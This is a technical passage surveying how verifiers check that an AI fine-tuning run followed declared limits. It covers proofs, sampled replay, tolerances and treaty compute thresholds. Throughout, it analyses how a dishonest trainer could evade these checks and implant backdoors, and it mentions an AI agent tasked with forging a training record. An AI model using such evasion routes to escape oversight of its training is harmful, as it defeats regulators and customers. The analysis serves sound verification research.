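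In the private mode, the random draw depends on a number that the trainer never reveals, so a trainer could try many numbers and keep the order of batches that suits it best. Mixing in a random value from an outside party after the trainer has committed to its number would prevent this.

For each step, the trainer proves that the computation satisfies a fixed system of equations, called a circuit. The circuit covers the forward pass, which computes the model's output and error; the backward pass, which computes the gradient; and the AdamW update. It also requires the frozen weights to match their published hashes. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the circuit rounds every value to a fixed number of binary digits and approximates functions such as the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. This raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2 to 3 per cent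 compared with ordinary training.

The last part is aggregation. Each step's proof includes hashes of the state before and after the step. A further proof confirms that two neighbouring step proofs are valid and that the second starts where the first ended. Merging proofs in pairs this way reduces 1,000 proofs to one in ten rounds. Akgül and colleagues report that merging 10,000 step proofs took 8.7 minutes on four graphics processors. The final proof was 4.1 megabytes, and checking it took 0.18 seconds on a laptop.

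Two details at the ends of the chain need repair. First, the paper defines the state hash in two ways. One definition hashes the current weights, so a verifier can compare the last value with the released model. The other hashes the previous value together with the update, the learning rate, the step number and the batch, which commits to the history but can't be computed from the released model alone. A verifier needs both values and a proof that they belong together. Second, the formal claim requires only that some sequence of averages satisfies the AdamW equations, not that the optimizer's averages start at zero.

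### The approximation budget and the missing step limit

The manifest contains an "approximation budget", which caps the numerical error from rounding and from approximating functions. It is easy to mistake for a limit on training, but a trainer could run a million steps without exceeding it.

The closest thing to a training limit is an entry for "epoch/batch budgets" in the description of the training program. The verification procedure checks the step proofs, the quotas and the links between states, but Akgül and colleagues do not describe comparing the final step number with a maximum. The quotas do not enforce such a maximum, because they apply to each epoch separately and a trainer could add epochs. The comparison would be easy to add because every record already contains the step number.

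The approximation budget does matter for checking the content of a step. Akgül and colleagues accept an updated weight if it differs from the calculated value by no more than the permitted softmax error plus the rounding error. The default softmax error alone is 0.003. With their constants (β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95), AdamW moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate in one step, apart from a small weight decay term. Xia and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.0002 in their tests. If the tolerance of 0.003 applies directly to the weights, as the text suggests, a verifier would accept a step in which the trainer didn't change the weights at all. Over 1,000 steps, the permitted errors could total 3 per weight, while honest training at that rate could move a weight by only about 0.2.

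A trainer can stay within the tolerances at every step and still make the errors accumulate in a chosen direction. Akgül and colleagues argue that nobody can exploit the tolerances because every step's proof enforces them, but the proofs cap only the error in each step. A safe design would compute the rounded update exactly, or at least keep the tolerance on the weights far below the learning rate.

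### Six attacks and the evidence for each

Akgül and colleagues list six things a dishonest trainer might do and assign a check to each.

| Attacker's action | Assigned check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A1: use examples that the policy forbids | proof of membership in the dataset, quotas | tested |
| A2: change hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) | constants in the circuit must match the manifest | tested |
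| A3: skip or duplicate steps | hash chain, matching states during aggregation | argument only |
| A4: alter the optimizer's state | AdamW equations in the circuit | argument only |
| A5: exceed the approximation budget | explicit tolerances and limits on table lookups | claim of success without data |
| A6: tamper with the manifest | notary's record from before training | argument only |

None of these attacks is the same as exceeding a step limit. Duplicating steps comes closest, but a trainer can exceed the limit with 5,000 steps that are all new and correct.

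For A2, the proofs failed immediately when the learning rate was briefly raised in some steps and β₂ was changed in others. The number of attempts is not reported, but that matters little for an exact comparison.

The simulation for A1 used federated training, in which many clients train on their own data and a server combines the results. When the verifier examined 10 per cent of the steps of 200 clients, it detected forbidden examples with a probability of over 99 per cent within two rounds. That probability depends heavily on how many steps the dishonest client falsified, which the paper does not report.

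The performance figures also leave questions open. A step proof took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16, with batches of 64 sequences and up to 2,048 tokens per sequence. At 31.2 seconds per step, the 1,000 steps of the worked example would take 8 hours and 40 minutes to prove, less than four times as long as the training itself. But proving time depends on the size of the base model, and Xia and colleagues' overview of verifiable AI lists that size as not reported. The stated epoch length is also inconsistent with the dataset sizes. Akgül and colleagues describe an epoch as 10,000 steps, which would need 640,000 examples at their batch size, but the larger of their two main datasets has 200,000.

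### VeriLoRA

Liao, Wang and colleagues, in *VeriLoRA*, which they presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026, give a more detailed account of what it takes to prove a step. Their proof also covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the update, but the update is simpler:

Aₜ₊₁ = Aₜ − η × ∂L/∂Aₜ, Bₜ₊₁ = Bₜ − η × ∂L/∂Bₜ,

where L is the error and the fractions are its gradients. This is plain gradient descent without AdamW's running averages. They describe it for adapters on the value matrices only, so a verifier could not apply the proof unchanged to the worked example, which has adapters on every layer.

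Most of the computation in a training step is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the trainer replies with a short polynomial, which halves the number of terms left. After the last round, the verifier checks one remaining value against the commitments. In practice, a hash of the earlier messages supplies the random numbers, so the two sides need not be in contact. The chance that a wrong product passes is at most md/|F|, where m is the number of rounds, d is the highest degree of the polynomials and |F| is the size of the number system, about 2²⁵⁴. For two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, m is 36 and d is 2, so the chance is below 2⁻²⁴⁷.

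Functions such as the softmax do not reduce to sums and products, so the trainer proves that each input-output pair it used appears in a public table of correct pairs. A single table covering all inputs to the softmax would be enormous, so Liao and colleagues split each input into five parts, look up each part in a table of 65,536 entries, and multiply the results.

The tests covered six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, using one sequence per batch on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Proving a training step took from 122 seconds for the smallest model to 249 seconds for the slowest of the large ones. Committing to the weights took another 156 to 554 seconds, and verification took 1.9 to 3.7 seconds.

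Xia and colleagues' overview takes its factor of a thousand from Liao and colleagues, whose own measurements give a smaller one. An ordinary training step on the 3-billion-parameter model took 0.89 seconds, and proving it took 122 seconds, about 137 times as long. Even with the time for committing to the weights, the factor is only a little over 300.

That is still far too slow for the worked example. Its 1,000 steps contain 64,000 sequences. At 122 to 249 seconds per sequence, proving them would keep one processor busy for three to six months, compared with two hours and twenty minutes of training. Verification would be a problem too, because Liao and colleagues do not merge the proofs of different steps. At 1.9 to 3.7 seconds each, checking 64,000 proofs would take between 33 and 66 hours. A verifier with access to the data could repeat the whole training in less time. The proofs would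 be worth the cost only if the data had to stay secret. (These estimates assume that a batch of 64 costs 64 times as much as a batch of one. Merging the proofs as Akgül and colleagues do would make verification much cheaper, but proving would take even longer.)

The verifier receives a set of proofs for each recorded step, so it can count these steps and enforce a limit on them. The starting adapter, however, is a secret input. The trainer commits to it and the protocol calls for random starting values, but Liao and colleagues describe no check that the trainer used them. The 5,000 private steps would therefore go undetected. The protocol also includes no proof of how the trainer chose each batch, so the verifier cannot tell whether the same text appears in every step.

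### Proofs that a model reaches a claimed value

All these costs grow with the number of steps. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, avoid this by proving something about the finished model instead. The auditor first chooses an objective, such as the model's average error in predicting the next token, and a range of acceptable values. The trainer commits to the weights θ. Only then does the auditor choose the test sequences S, so the trainer cannot tune the model to them. Finally, the trainer proves that

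v = L(f(θ, S)),

where f is the model's computation and L the objective, and the auditor accepts if v is within the range. The proof covers a forward pass but no backward pass and no optimizer.

With a test sequence of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion parameters. Verification takes less than half a second. Neither time depends on how many steps the trainer ran. For comparison, they cite 882 seconds per training step for Kaizen, an earlier system that proves complete steps, on an image model with only 10 million parameters. They calculated their own times by adding separate measurements of the main operations only, taken on artificial numbers with the dimensions of real models, so a complete proof for a real model could take longer.

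Such a proof cannot enforce a step limit, because the statement it proves covers the weights and the test sequences but not the number of steps. Two trainers who reached the same weights, one after 1,000 steps and the other after 6,000, could give the same valid proof. Liang and colleagues say that their protocol does not cover the training procedure, and that nobody should read the certificate as a general guarantee of a model's origin.

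The objective would work poorly as an indirect limit on training steps. If an auditor rejected any model whose error was lower than 1,000 steps could plausibly achieve, an honest trainer with better data might be rejected despite staying within the limit. A dishonest trainer could spend the extra 5,000 steps on a different subject, which might leave the measured error unchanged or even raise it. Liang and colleagues cite published experiments in which further training on specialist text reduced the error on biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99, while in another measurement the error on the model's original kind of text rose from 1.19 to 1.63. An auditor who tested only the original kind of text could wrongly conclude that a heavily trained model had been trained badly.

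The method suits a customer who suspects that the trainer did too little. Liang and colleagues' protocol can also compare the finished model with an earlier committed version, so a trainer who skipped most of the work would struggle to prove the promised improvement. It could also suit a regulator who cares more about a particular ability than the length of training, although the result would apply only to the chosen test sequences.

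### Which check rejects which violation

A customer who paid for 1,000 training steps should require the final step number in the chain to equal 1,000, while a regulator who set a maximum can accept any number up to that maximum.

A check on entry numbers can miss repeated text. Two dataset entries can contain the same text but have different hashes because their source labels differ, and the check would count them as separate examples. To enforce a limit on distinct text, the verifier also needs proof that the committed dataset contains no duplicate text.

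The table applies to training that the trainer recorded or that affected the recorded starting state. It assumes that a sound proof covers every step and that the numerical tolerance is small compared with an update.

| Violation | Case in the worked example | Check that rejects it | What the verifier must fix beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra steps | 6,000 recorded steps | final step number against the limit | the maximum, and numbering that rises by one |
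| Larger batches | 640 sequences per step | batch size in every step's proof | number and length of sequences per update |
| Repeated data | ten passes over the same text | count of how often each example occurs | permitted number of passes, a dataset without duplicates |
| Changed hyperparameters | learning rate four times too high | constants in the update equations against the manifest | the full schedule and all constants |
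| Skipped steps | 200 updates left out | update equations, matching states between steps, final step number | the exact number of steps owed |
| Trained starting adapter | 5,000 steps before the record begins | first state against the untrained one | B at zero, A from an outside seed, optimizer averages at zero |

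## Checking a sample of the training steps

Proving every step in zero knowledge takes far longer than training, so a verifier may prefer to replay a random sample of steps. In the worked example, the whole run takes about 140 minutes on one chip, and replaying 1 per cent of its steps takes less than a minute and a half. The assurance this gives depends on how many steps the trainer falsified. A step is invalid if the agreed update, applied to the recorded starting state and batch, does not give the recorded result.

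### Committing first and drawing afterwards

The trainer first publishes the last hash of the chained record, which fixes every state and batch. The steps to check are drawn only after that. For each step, the trainer hands over the state before it, the batch and the state after it. The verifier compares all three with their hashes, runs the update and checks whether the result matches the recorded state. As in REPLAYAUDIT, the record must include the optimizer's averages and the state of the random number generator, or replaying an honest step could give a different result.

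A trainer who knew the draw in advance could falsify only the steps that nobody would replay. The trainer must also be unable to influence the draw. If the draw depended only on the trainer's record, the trainer could compute it privately and keep making trivial changes to the record until the draw missed every invalid step. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) suggests deriving the draw from a public ledger's next block, which does not exist yet when the trainer commits.

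In AFTune, a system by Jin and colleagues, the customer draws the sample of training steps to check. They advise customers to wait until training has finished before checking, because a provider who sees checks during the run can learn how often the customer checks, and perhaps where.

SciCheck draws the steps to check after each epoch, so the trainer can delete the rest of that epoch's saved states. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this has a weakness, because if the total number of draws is fixed, the trainer can tell after each one how many are left.

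### The chance of detection

Suppose the verifier replays each step with probability p, independently of the others, and that replaying an invalid step always exposes it. A single invalid step escapes with probability 1 − p. If there are k of them, all escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the verifier detects at least one with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Invalid steps (k) | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 10% |
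|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Average replay time in the worked example | 1.4 minutes | 7 minutes | 14 minutes |

A verifier is therefore likely to catch widespread tampering by replaying only a few steps. A trainer who uses undeclared text in 300 of the 1,000 steps has only a 5 per cent chance of escaping a check that replays about ten steps. But a trainer who falsifies one step has a 99 per cent chance of escaping the same check, and the verifier would have to replay 95 per cent of the run to have a 95 per cent chance of catching that step.

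The formula doesn't account for how much an invalid step changes. This matters for a training limit because one step can contain any amount of undeclared training. Suppose the trainer runs 5,000 extra steps in private and records the result as a single step. Every later step is still valid because its replay starts from the recorded state. Of the 1,000 recorded steps, 999 are valid, so k is 1.

Checking every step for oversized weight changes can close much of this gap and takes little compute. As the previous section noted, AdamW moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate in one step. A verifier who can read all the recorded states could reject any step in which a weight moved much further than that, without replaying the step. The trainer would then have to spread the extra movement over more steps, which raises k. In the worked example, this check means reading about 530 gigabytes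 once, provided the trainer kept every state.

### Too little training and too much

Jin and colleagues calculated how well their system, AFTune, would detect different attacks. AFTune divides the training run into blocks small enough for a trusted execution environment with 16 gigabytes of memory, such as four neighbouring layers over eight steps. The provider stores each block's inputs and outputs and sends their hashes to the customer. The environment can recompute any block separately. Each block's inputs are the outputs of neighbouring blocks, and this chain leads back to the customer's data and the base model. The provider keeps the base model secret but has published its hash.

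For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, 2,048 training examples in batches of 16 make 128 steps. With blocks of four layers and eight steps, that gives 8 × 16 = 128 blocks. If k of N blocks are invalid and the customer checks m different ones, the probability of detection is

P = 1 − C(N − k, m) / C(N, m).

This is slightly higher than the formula for independent draws gives, because the customer never checks the same block twice. The table gives the detection probabilities that Jin and colleagues report for this block size.

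| Attack | Extent | Share of blocks checked | Probability of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping steps | half the steps | 5% | 99.3% |
| Skipping steps | a quarter of the steps | 5% | 87.3% |
| Replacing training data | 10% of examples | 20% | 35.9% |
| Replacing training data, checks only on input blocks | 10% of examples | 10% | 97.8% |
| Replacing the model in one step | all layers | 20% | 87.3% |
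| Altering weights in one step | 20% of weights | 30% | 51.4% |
| Altering weights in one step | 10% of weights | 50% | 50.0% |

The share checked differs from row to row, which makes the weakest case look better than it is. An attacker who alters 10 per cent of the weights in one step can fit the change into a single block, so the probability of detection equals the share of blocks checked. Checking 5 per cent is enough against skipped steps, but it would detect this attack only about 5 per cent of the time.

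The reported 97.8 per cent detection rate for checks on input blocks also needs careful reading. Input blocks contain the first layers, where the training text enters the model. There are only 16 of them, and two contain replaced examples, so checking a random 10 per cent of them would detect the attack less than a quarter of the time. The reported rate fits only if the customer checks a number of input blocks equal to 10 per cent of the whole grid, which is about 13 of the 16.

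Jin and colleagues tested the replay against two published methods of implanting a backdoor by editing weights. Each attack altered four layers, and when the customer checked the two affected blocks, the recomputed values differed clearly from the recorded ones, exposing the edits. The table's probabilities all come from the formula rather than from these tests.

Jin and colleagues consider providers who only want to save money and providers who want to implant a backdoor. A provider who skips half the steps saves half the work but leaves 64 of the 128 blocks invalid, so skipping more steps saves more work but raises the risk of detection. Jin and colleagues suggest choosing the share of blocks to check by estimating how much cheating would be worthwhile for a provider who swaps in a cheaper model. They advise checking a larger share if the provider is actively malicious.

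The reasoning about savings fails for a training limit, which has to catch providers who train too much. A provider gains the same advantage from 5,000 extra steps however many blocks they invalidate. If the provider inserts the result at one point in the record, it invalidates only the eight blocks that together cover all the layers at that point. A customer who checked 5 per cent of the blocks would have about a 37 per cent chance of noticing, compared with 99.3 per cent if the provider had skipped half the steps. If the extra training changed only four neighbouring layers, just one block would be invalid.

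For replaced models, Jin and colleagues recommend checking one group of layers at every stage of training, which would also help here. In this example, that means checking 16 blocks, or 12.5 per cent, and it catches every insertion that changes all the layers by more than the tolerance. The chance of catching an insertion confined to one group of layers is one in eight.

AFTune slowed full fine-tuning of this model by 21 per cent at the block size in the table, and adapter training by 16 to 17 per cent. The provider also had to store about 115 gigabytes for every 2,048 sequences used in adapter training, mostly values passed between layers. The worked example has 31 times as many sequences, so it would need about 3.6 terabytes if they were equally long.

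### Replay on the trainer's own machine

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, shift most of the work from the verifier to the trainer. They want researchers to be able to show that they trained a model as claimed without others repeating an expensive run. A protected program runs alongside the training, records every update in a signed chain, and immediately replays randomly chosen updates on the trainer's hardware. The verifier later reads the record on a single processor core, using a fixed amount of memory regardless of the record's length. A step limit is easy to enforce because each update has its own entry.

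Each entry contains fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer's state before and after the update, and a hash of the batch. It also contains fingerprints of every short stretch of text in the batch, so someone who has a particular text can check whether the recorded run used it. The chain also fixes the compiled update program and limits its size, because a large enough program could contain its own training data and teach the model things that appear in no batch.

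After every update, the program hashes a sketch of each weight matrix θ instead of the full matrix. The sketch is the product θQ, where Q is a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns than θ. The columns of Q are orthonormal, meaning they have length one and are at right angles to each other, so QᵀQ = I.

The sketch misses a change δ to a row of the matrix only if δQ = 0. If Q has l columns and is chosen at random, any such change alters at least l + 1 entries of the row. For a row of 4,096 weights and a sketch 1 per cent as wide, l is 41, so a change that the sketch misses must alter at least 42 weights in that row. Liu and Sharma's idea is that tampering either shows up in the sketch or alters enough weights for a random check to find it.

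When the program replays an update, it compares the sketches, the complete optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight. The soundness theorem states that a record with at least k invalid updates passes with a probability of at most ε̄ᵏ, where

ε̄ = max(1 − p × g/|Θ|, 1 − p).

Here p is the probability of replaying an update, |Θ| is the number of weights and g is the smallest number of weights that an invisible change can affect. (The formula leaves out a negligible term for breaking the cryptography.)

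The second expression in the brackets applies when tampering alters the optimizer's state, as training on different data with AdamW normally would. It gives a 1 per cent chance of detecting a single invalid update. The first expression applies when tampering changes only the weights and the sketch misses the change, so that only the one randomly chosen weight can reveal it. With g = 42, p = 1 per cent and a model of 2.02 billion weights, the probability of detection is 0.01 × 42 / (2.02 × 10⁹), or about one in five billion.

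The theorem has to use the worse of the two, so for k = 1 it guarantees almost nothing. Even for k = 300, the guaranteed probability of detection is only about one in 16 million, compared with 95 per cent under the simple formula. A verifier could make the simple formula apply again by requiring the program, which already has both versions in memory, to compare all the weights whenever it replays an update. The guarantee for the released model is already strong because the record contains a full hash of it.

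### Tests of Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma tested detection on a model with 100 million parameters by replaying 1 per cent of the updates. They replaced, added or removed training sequences and detected the change almost every time once the amount reached what earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. The detection rates closely matched their theoretical estimate. However, they spread the altered sequences evenly over the run, which made many updates invalid. By the sampling formula, the same sequences packed into one update would usually have escaped detection.

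They also altered weights directly. The sketch detected almost all random changes across the model. Changes confined to particular parts sometimes went undetected, but these hardly affected the model's output.

The larger models were used to measure overhead. With 2.02 billion parameters split between two H100 processors, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. This overhead is small compared with that of zero-knowledge proofs of every step.

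Another experiment tested an attacker who knows the sketch, since Q is visible in the record. This attacker trains honestly, then adjusts the finished 100-million-parameter model to change its answers on chosen text without changing its other answers or its sketch. In one version, every adjustment Δ is first multiplied by (I − QQᵀ), which removes the part that would change the sketch. The sketch still detected every attack that Liu and Sharma report, with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁵. They also found that keeping the sketch error low made it harder to change the chosen answers without damaging the rest.

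This result is less reassuring than it appears. In exact arithmetic,

Δ(I − QQᵀ)Q = ΔQ − ΔQ(QᵀQ) = 0,

so the sketch should not have changed at all, and the detections probably came from rounding errors. An attacker who computed with higher precision might avoid them. There is also a mismatch between the test and the protocol. The test compares the numbers in two sketches within a tolerance, but the protocol as written hashes those numbers, and hashes can only match exactly.

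### The protected program

All of this depends on the program that writes the record, which runs on a machine the suspect controls. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can change the training script, data, memory and storage, but cannot extract the program's code, imitate it or modify it unnoticed. Their formal proof relies on a stronger component, a virtual machine that produces a cryptographic proof of its own execution. The version they measured instead uses obfuscation, which makes the code deliberately hard to understand. The 19 per cent overhead was therefore measured on a system with a weaker guarantee than the theorem's.

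Part of the program shares a Python environment with the trainer's own code, and Liu and Sharma call its protection there best-effort. As a first test, they gave the software to an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, and told it to forge a valid record for a model trained on undeclared data. It had not succeeded after eight hours. They had no professional security audit and do not claim that the obfuscation is secure against every attack. A trainer who broke the obfuscation could invent the whole record, including the replays, and the probability p would then be meaningless.

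The proof also assumes that the verifier counts an aborted run as a rejection. This rule is essential because a trainer could otherwise restart whenever the program happened to replay an invalid update. Liu and Sharma argue that restarting would be impractical anyway, because it would take 100 full runs on average to get a bad record accepted. But the average is 1/(1 − p)ᵏ, so it falls as the number of invalid updates, k, falls. At p = 1 per cent, it is about 20 runs for 300 invalid updates, fewer than three for 100 and barely more than one for a single update.

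### Added data and the test by Choi and colleagues

An older method, proposed by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), needs neither replay nor a protected program. Language models briefly memorise the text they have just trained on, so a saved model should do unusually well on the batches listed immediately before it. If it does not, the trainer probably used different data.

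Liu and Sharma compared the two approaches and found that the memorisation test could not reliably detect added data, because the declared text was still in the run and left its usual trace. Their own system detected additions as well as replacements and removals, again with the altered sequences spread over the run.

A second comparison supports the same conclusion. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that tested signed manifests, tried to change a model's answers to chosen prompts by adding a small malicious component to its updates. The attack succeeded in 86 per cent of cases both with no verification and when it also had to pass a version of the memorisation test.

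This is a serious gap for a training limit, because a trainer who exceeds the limit usually does so by adding training. The memorisation test is better suited to a customer who wants to know whether the provider used the data at all.

### What the tolerance lets through

The sampling formula assumes that a replay always exposes an invalid step. In practice the verifier has to accept small differences, because computers round after every operation, which makes the result depend on the order. One processor may add a thousand numbers from left to right while another adds them in groups, and their totals can differ in the last digits. The differences grow as training continues from slightly different weights.

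The verifier therefore sets a tolerance. If it is too low, honest trainers fail whenever their hardware differs from the verifier's. A higher tolerance reduces false rejections but lets larger changes go undetected. As with the tolerances in Verifiable Fine-Tuning, the trainer can make changes within the tolerance at every step, and even replaying the whole run would not detect them.

Whether a tolerance is small depends on what the verifier compares it with. Jin and colleagues measure differences relative to the size of the weights. For a weight of 0.02, a tolerance of 0.1 per cent would allow a difference of 0.00002. At the 0.00001 learning rate they used for language models, AdamW would need about two steps to move a weight that far. Nguyen and colleagues measure differences relative to how far the weights moved during the replayed segment. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, a trainer can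 divert the run by at most 1 per cent of the total distance the weights travel.

The number format also affects which changes a check can detect. Jin and colleagues looked for the smallest changes that would make a model misbehave. When they altered the values passing between layers as the model answered a prompt, many successful changes were no larger than the ordinary rounding differences of the 16-bit format bfloat16. Using 32-bit numbers shrank those differences by three to four orders of magnitude and made the changes detectable. Successful changes to the weights were much larger than the rounding differences even in bfloat16. However, they calculated each attack as a single change rather than spreading it over many steps.

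### Comparing gradients instead of weights

OVIG sets its tolerance by experiment. Before training starts, somebody runs the first part of the job honestly on different processors and records how much the gradients differ. Su and colleagues used ten types of graphics processor from two manufacturers. They sort the differences by size, take the values at a series of percentiles and multiply them by three as a safety margin. Limits at several percentiles are harder to meet than a limit on a single overall distance, which could hide a large change in a few places.

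The trainer saves its state at regular intervals. To check an interval, a committee replays it from the saved starting state. The committee then uses the same batch to compute the gradient at its own result and at the trainer's, and compares the two gradients. Every percentile of the difference has to stay within the limit.

In the main test, Su and colleagues attacked 200 of 1,000 intervals. They left out a tenth of the batch, reused an old gradient, computed with lower precision than declared, or slightly altered the input, for example by changing one word fragment. They did this for four models, with intervals of 1 to 4,000 steps. OVIG accepted none of the attacked intervals and rejected none of the honest ones. For one-step intervals, the gradient differences typically exceeded the limit by a factor of 700 to 2 million.

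The committee ran its check on all 1,000 intervals, so the result shows how well the check separates attacked intervals from honest ones, but not how often a sample would include an attacked one. A random sample of 5 per cent of the intervals would miss a single attacked interval 95 times out of 100.

Su and colleagues also tested an attacker who adapted the attack on chosen prompts by using the largest malicious component that would still pass the check. On a language model with 4 billion parameters, OVIG limited this component to about a millionth of full strength, and the attack's success rate fell from 86 per cent to zero. This test is better evidence about the check's tolerance than the first, because the attacker used all of that tolerance in each of 100 steps.

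They limit their claim to deviations visible in the gradients and exclude attacks aimed directly at the optimizer's state. None of their attacks consisted of extra training steps. Several thousand extra steps would probably change the gradients by far more than rounding does. Replaying the affected interval should therefore expose them, but the committee would first have to select that interval.

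OVIG uses a financial penalty to make up for the low chance that any given interval is checked. The trainer pays a deposit and loses some or all of it if a check fails. For a job in their cost study, Su and colleagues calculate a deposit of 493 dollars when the committee checks 5 per cent of the intervals and 2,436 dollars when it checks 1 per cent. Such a deposit deters only a trainer whose gain from cheating is known and can be expressed in money. It would not deter a government from secretly exceeding an agreed training limit.

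### Statistics without replay

SciCheck combines replay with a check that takes less computation. The verifier trains its own model under the same settings and compares that model's gradient statistics with those the trainer submitted. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on small networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. The comparison detected runs in which somebody had reversed the sign of enough gradients, but it could not distinguish honest runs from invented ones that reused genuine statistics.

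Only replay caught the invented runs. Nguyen and colleagues give the probability of detection as at least 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. This has the same form as the earlier formula, but here s is the share of segments the trainer invented and k is the number the verifier replays. If half the segments are invented, replaying five gives a 97 per cent chance of detection. The whole system rejected between 0 and 4.4 per cent of honest runs, depending on the network. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as one training run, mostly because the verifier had to train its own model. That rules the system out for the worked example, where a verifier with the data could repeat the whole run with less work.

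### Longer intervals and false rejections

Saving the state less often reduces storage. For a run of a million steps with 24.9 million trainable numbers, Su and colleagues cut it from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes by saving every 2,000 steps instead of every step. But rounding differences have more time to grow in a long interval, so the verifier needs a higher tolerance. Proof-of-Learning, an earlier replay scheme, measures the overall distance between weights. When Su and colleagues used that measure in place of OVIG's profile, the adaptive attack on the language model never succeeded with intervals of one step but always succeeded with intervals of 2,000 steps. With its own profile, OVIG blocked the attack at both lengths.

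Longer intervals also weaken the sampling at any tolerance, because k in the formula counts invalid intervals, and one interval can contain many invalid steps. Suppose the verifier in the worked example replays a tenth of the run. If it samples steps individually, it will almost certainly catch at least one of 100 invalid steps. But if it samples one of ten 100-step intervals, a trainer can put all the invalid steps in the same interval and escape detection nine times out of ten.

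Checking more intervals makes an audit more likely to reject an honest trainer, just as it makes detecting a dishonest one more likely. If an honest interval fails with probability f, an honest trainer fails an audit of q intervals with probability 1 − (1 − f)^q, assuming the failures are independent. In one of Su and colleagues' tests, a limit calibrated on mathematical text rejected 1.1 per cent of honest intervals from a general instruction dataset. At that rate, about a quarter of honest trainers would fail an audit of 25 intervals. To keep that share to 0.5 per cent, the figure Su and colleagues use in calculating deposits, f would have to be about 0.02 per cent.

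The verifier can avoid many of these errors by repeating a failed check on the type of hardware the trainer used before rejecting the run. Liu and Sharma replayed the beginning of a small training run on identical hardware and got exactly the same numbers, so they had no rounding differences to allow for.

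## Training that never enters the record

A valid proof or a successful replay shows that the trainer did the declared work. That is enough for a customer who paid for 1,000 steps and worries about getting fewer, but a regulator who sets a maximum needs to know that the trainer did no training beyond what was declared. Evidence about one run cannot show this, because any extra training may have happened on another machine or a month earlier.

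The chained record of steps lets the verifier enforce a limit on updates to the released weights without knowing what else the trainer's computers did. If every step is valid and the record leads without a gap from the published base model and an untrained adapter to the released adapter, those 1,000 updates fully account for the released weights. The record can't enforce a limit on total computation, because that limit covers every machine the trainer could have used. Even the protected program in *Training Witnesses* records only the run it accompanies.

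### What a valid record can leave out

Suppose the trainer in the worked example runs the fine-tuning 50 times, with the text in a different order each time, and submits only the best run. The record contains that run's 1,000 valid steps. The other 49 runs used 49 × 4.2 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations and are not in it. The trainer has complied with an agreement that allows 1,000 updates to the released adapter, but has used fifty times the compute allowed by one that limits total operations to 4.2 × 10¹⁸. The verifier receives the same evidence under either agreement.

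A search for good hyperparameters has the same effect. Trying 24 combinations of settings, with a full run for each, takes about 1.0 × 10²⁰ operations. The manifest fixes the chosen settings before the declared run begins, but it doesn't record how the trainer found them.

A verifier can make discarded runs harder to hide by supplying the random seed for each run and counting how many seeds the trainer requests. The trainer could then not pick the best of 50 official runs unnoticed. It could still experiment privately with its own seeds and apply what it learned about the settings to the one official run.

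Discarded runs and searches pass little information to the released model. Choosing one run out of 50 conveys less than 6 bits, and choosing one of 24 combinations of settings conveys less than 5. A lucky run or better settings may improve the model enough to be useful, but choosing them won't teach it a new subject.

Training data can carry far more. A trainer can have a larger model write the text, and producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. If a model with 400 billion parameters writes all 131 million tokens, this takes

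2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.31 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁰ operations,

or 25 times the declared run. If the trainer keeps only the best tenth of what the model writes, the figure is 250 times. The declared run then transfers some of the larger model's abilities to the adapter, while the verifier sees an ordinary committed dataset. The model that writes the text could itself be the product of undeclared training.

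| Undeclared work | Operations | Compared with the declared run | What reaches the released adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 discarded runs | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 49 times | a choice of one run in 50 |
| 24 trial runs to find settings | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 24 times | a few numbers in the manifest |
| A larger model writes the text | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 25 times | 131 million tokens |
| The same, keeping a tenth | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 250 times | 131 million selected tokens |
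| A separate model, never released | any number | any multiple | nothing |

All five pass every check on the declared run. Whether they break the agreement depends on its wording, so the parties have to specify whether their limit covers the updates to the released weights, all the computation that contributed to those weights, or everything the trainer's chips did. The European Commission's rule on synthetic data includes computation beyond the final run, but a regulator can't check the developer's figure from a record of the fine-tuning.

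### How large the limits are

A verifier of total computation will always have some operations it cannot explain. This is tolerable only if they are few compared with the limit, and the limits in proposed treaties vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international agreements or for ways of verifying them. Of the four that set thresholds, one prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, one above 10²⁵, and two above 10²⁷. One of the four also prohibits post-training (further training of an existing model, such as fine-tuning) above 10²³ operations. Three require licences or monitoring below their prohibitions, starting at 10²² operations in one and 10²⁵ in the other two.

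The worked example stays below 10²² operations, far below any of these totals, even if writing its data took 250 times its own computation. The danger for a treaty is a large group of chips whose work nobody has explained. The table shows how long such a group would take to reach each prohibited total, assuming H100 chips running at half their peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| Prohibited above | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
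|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 23 days | 2.3 days | 5.6 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 7.6 months | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 63 years | 6.3 years | 7.6 months |

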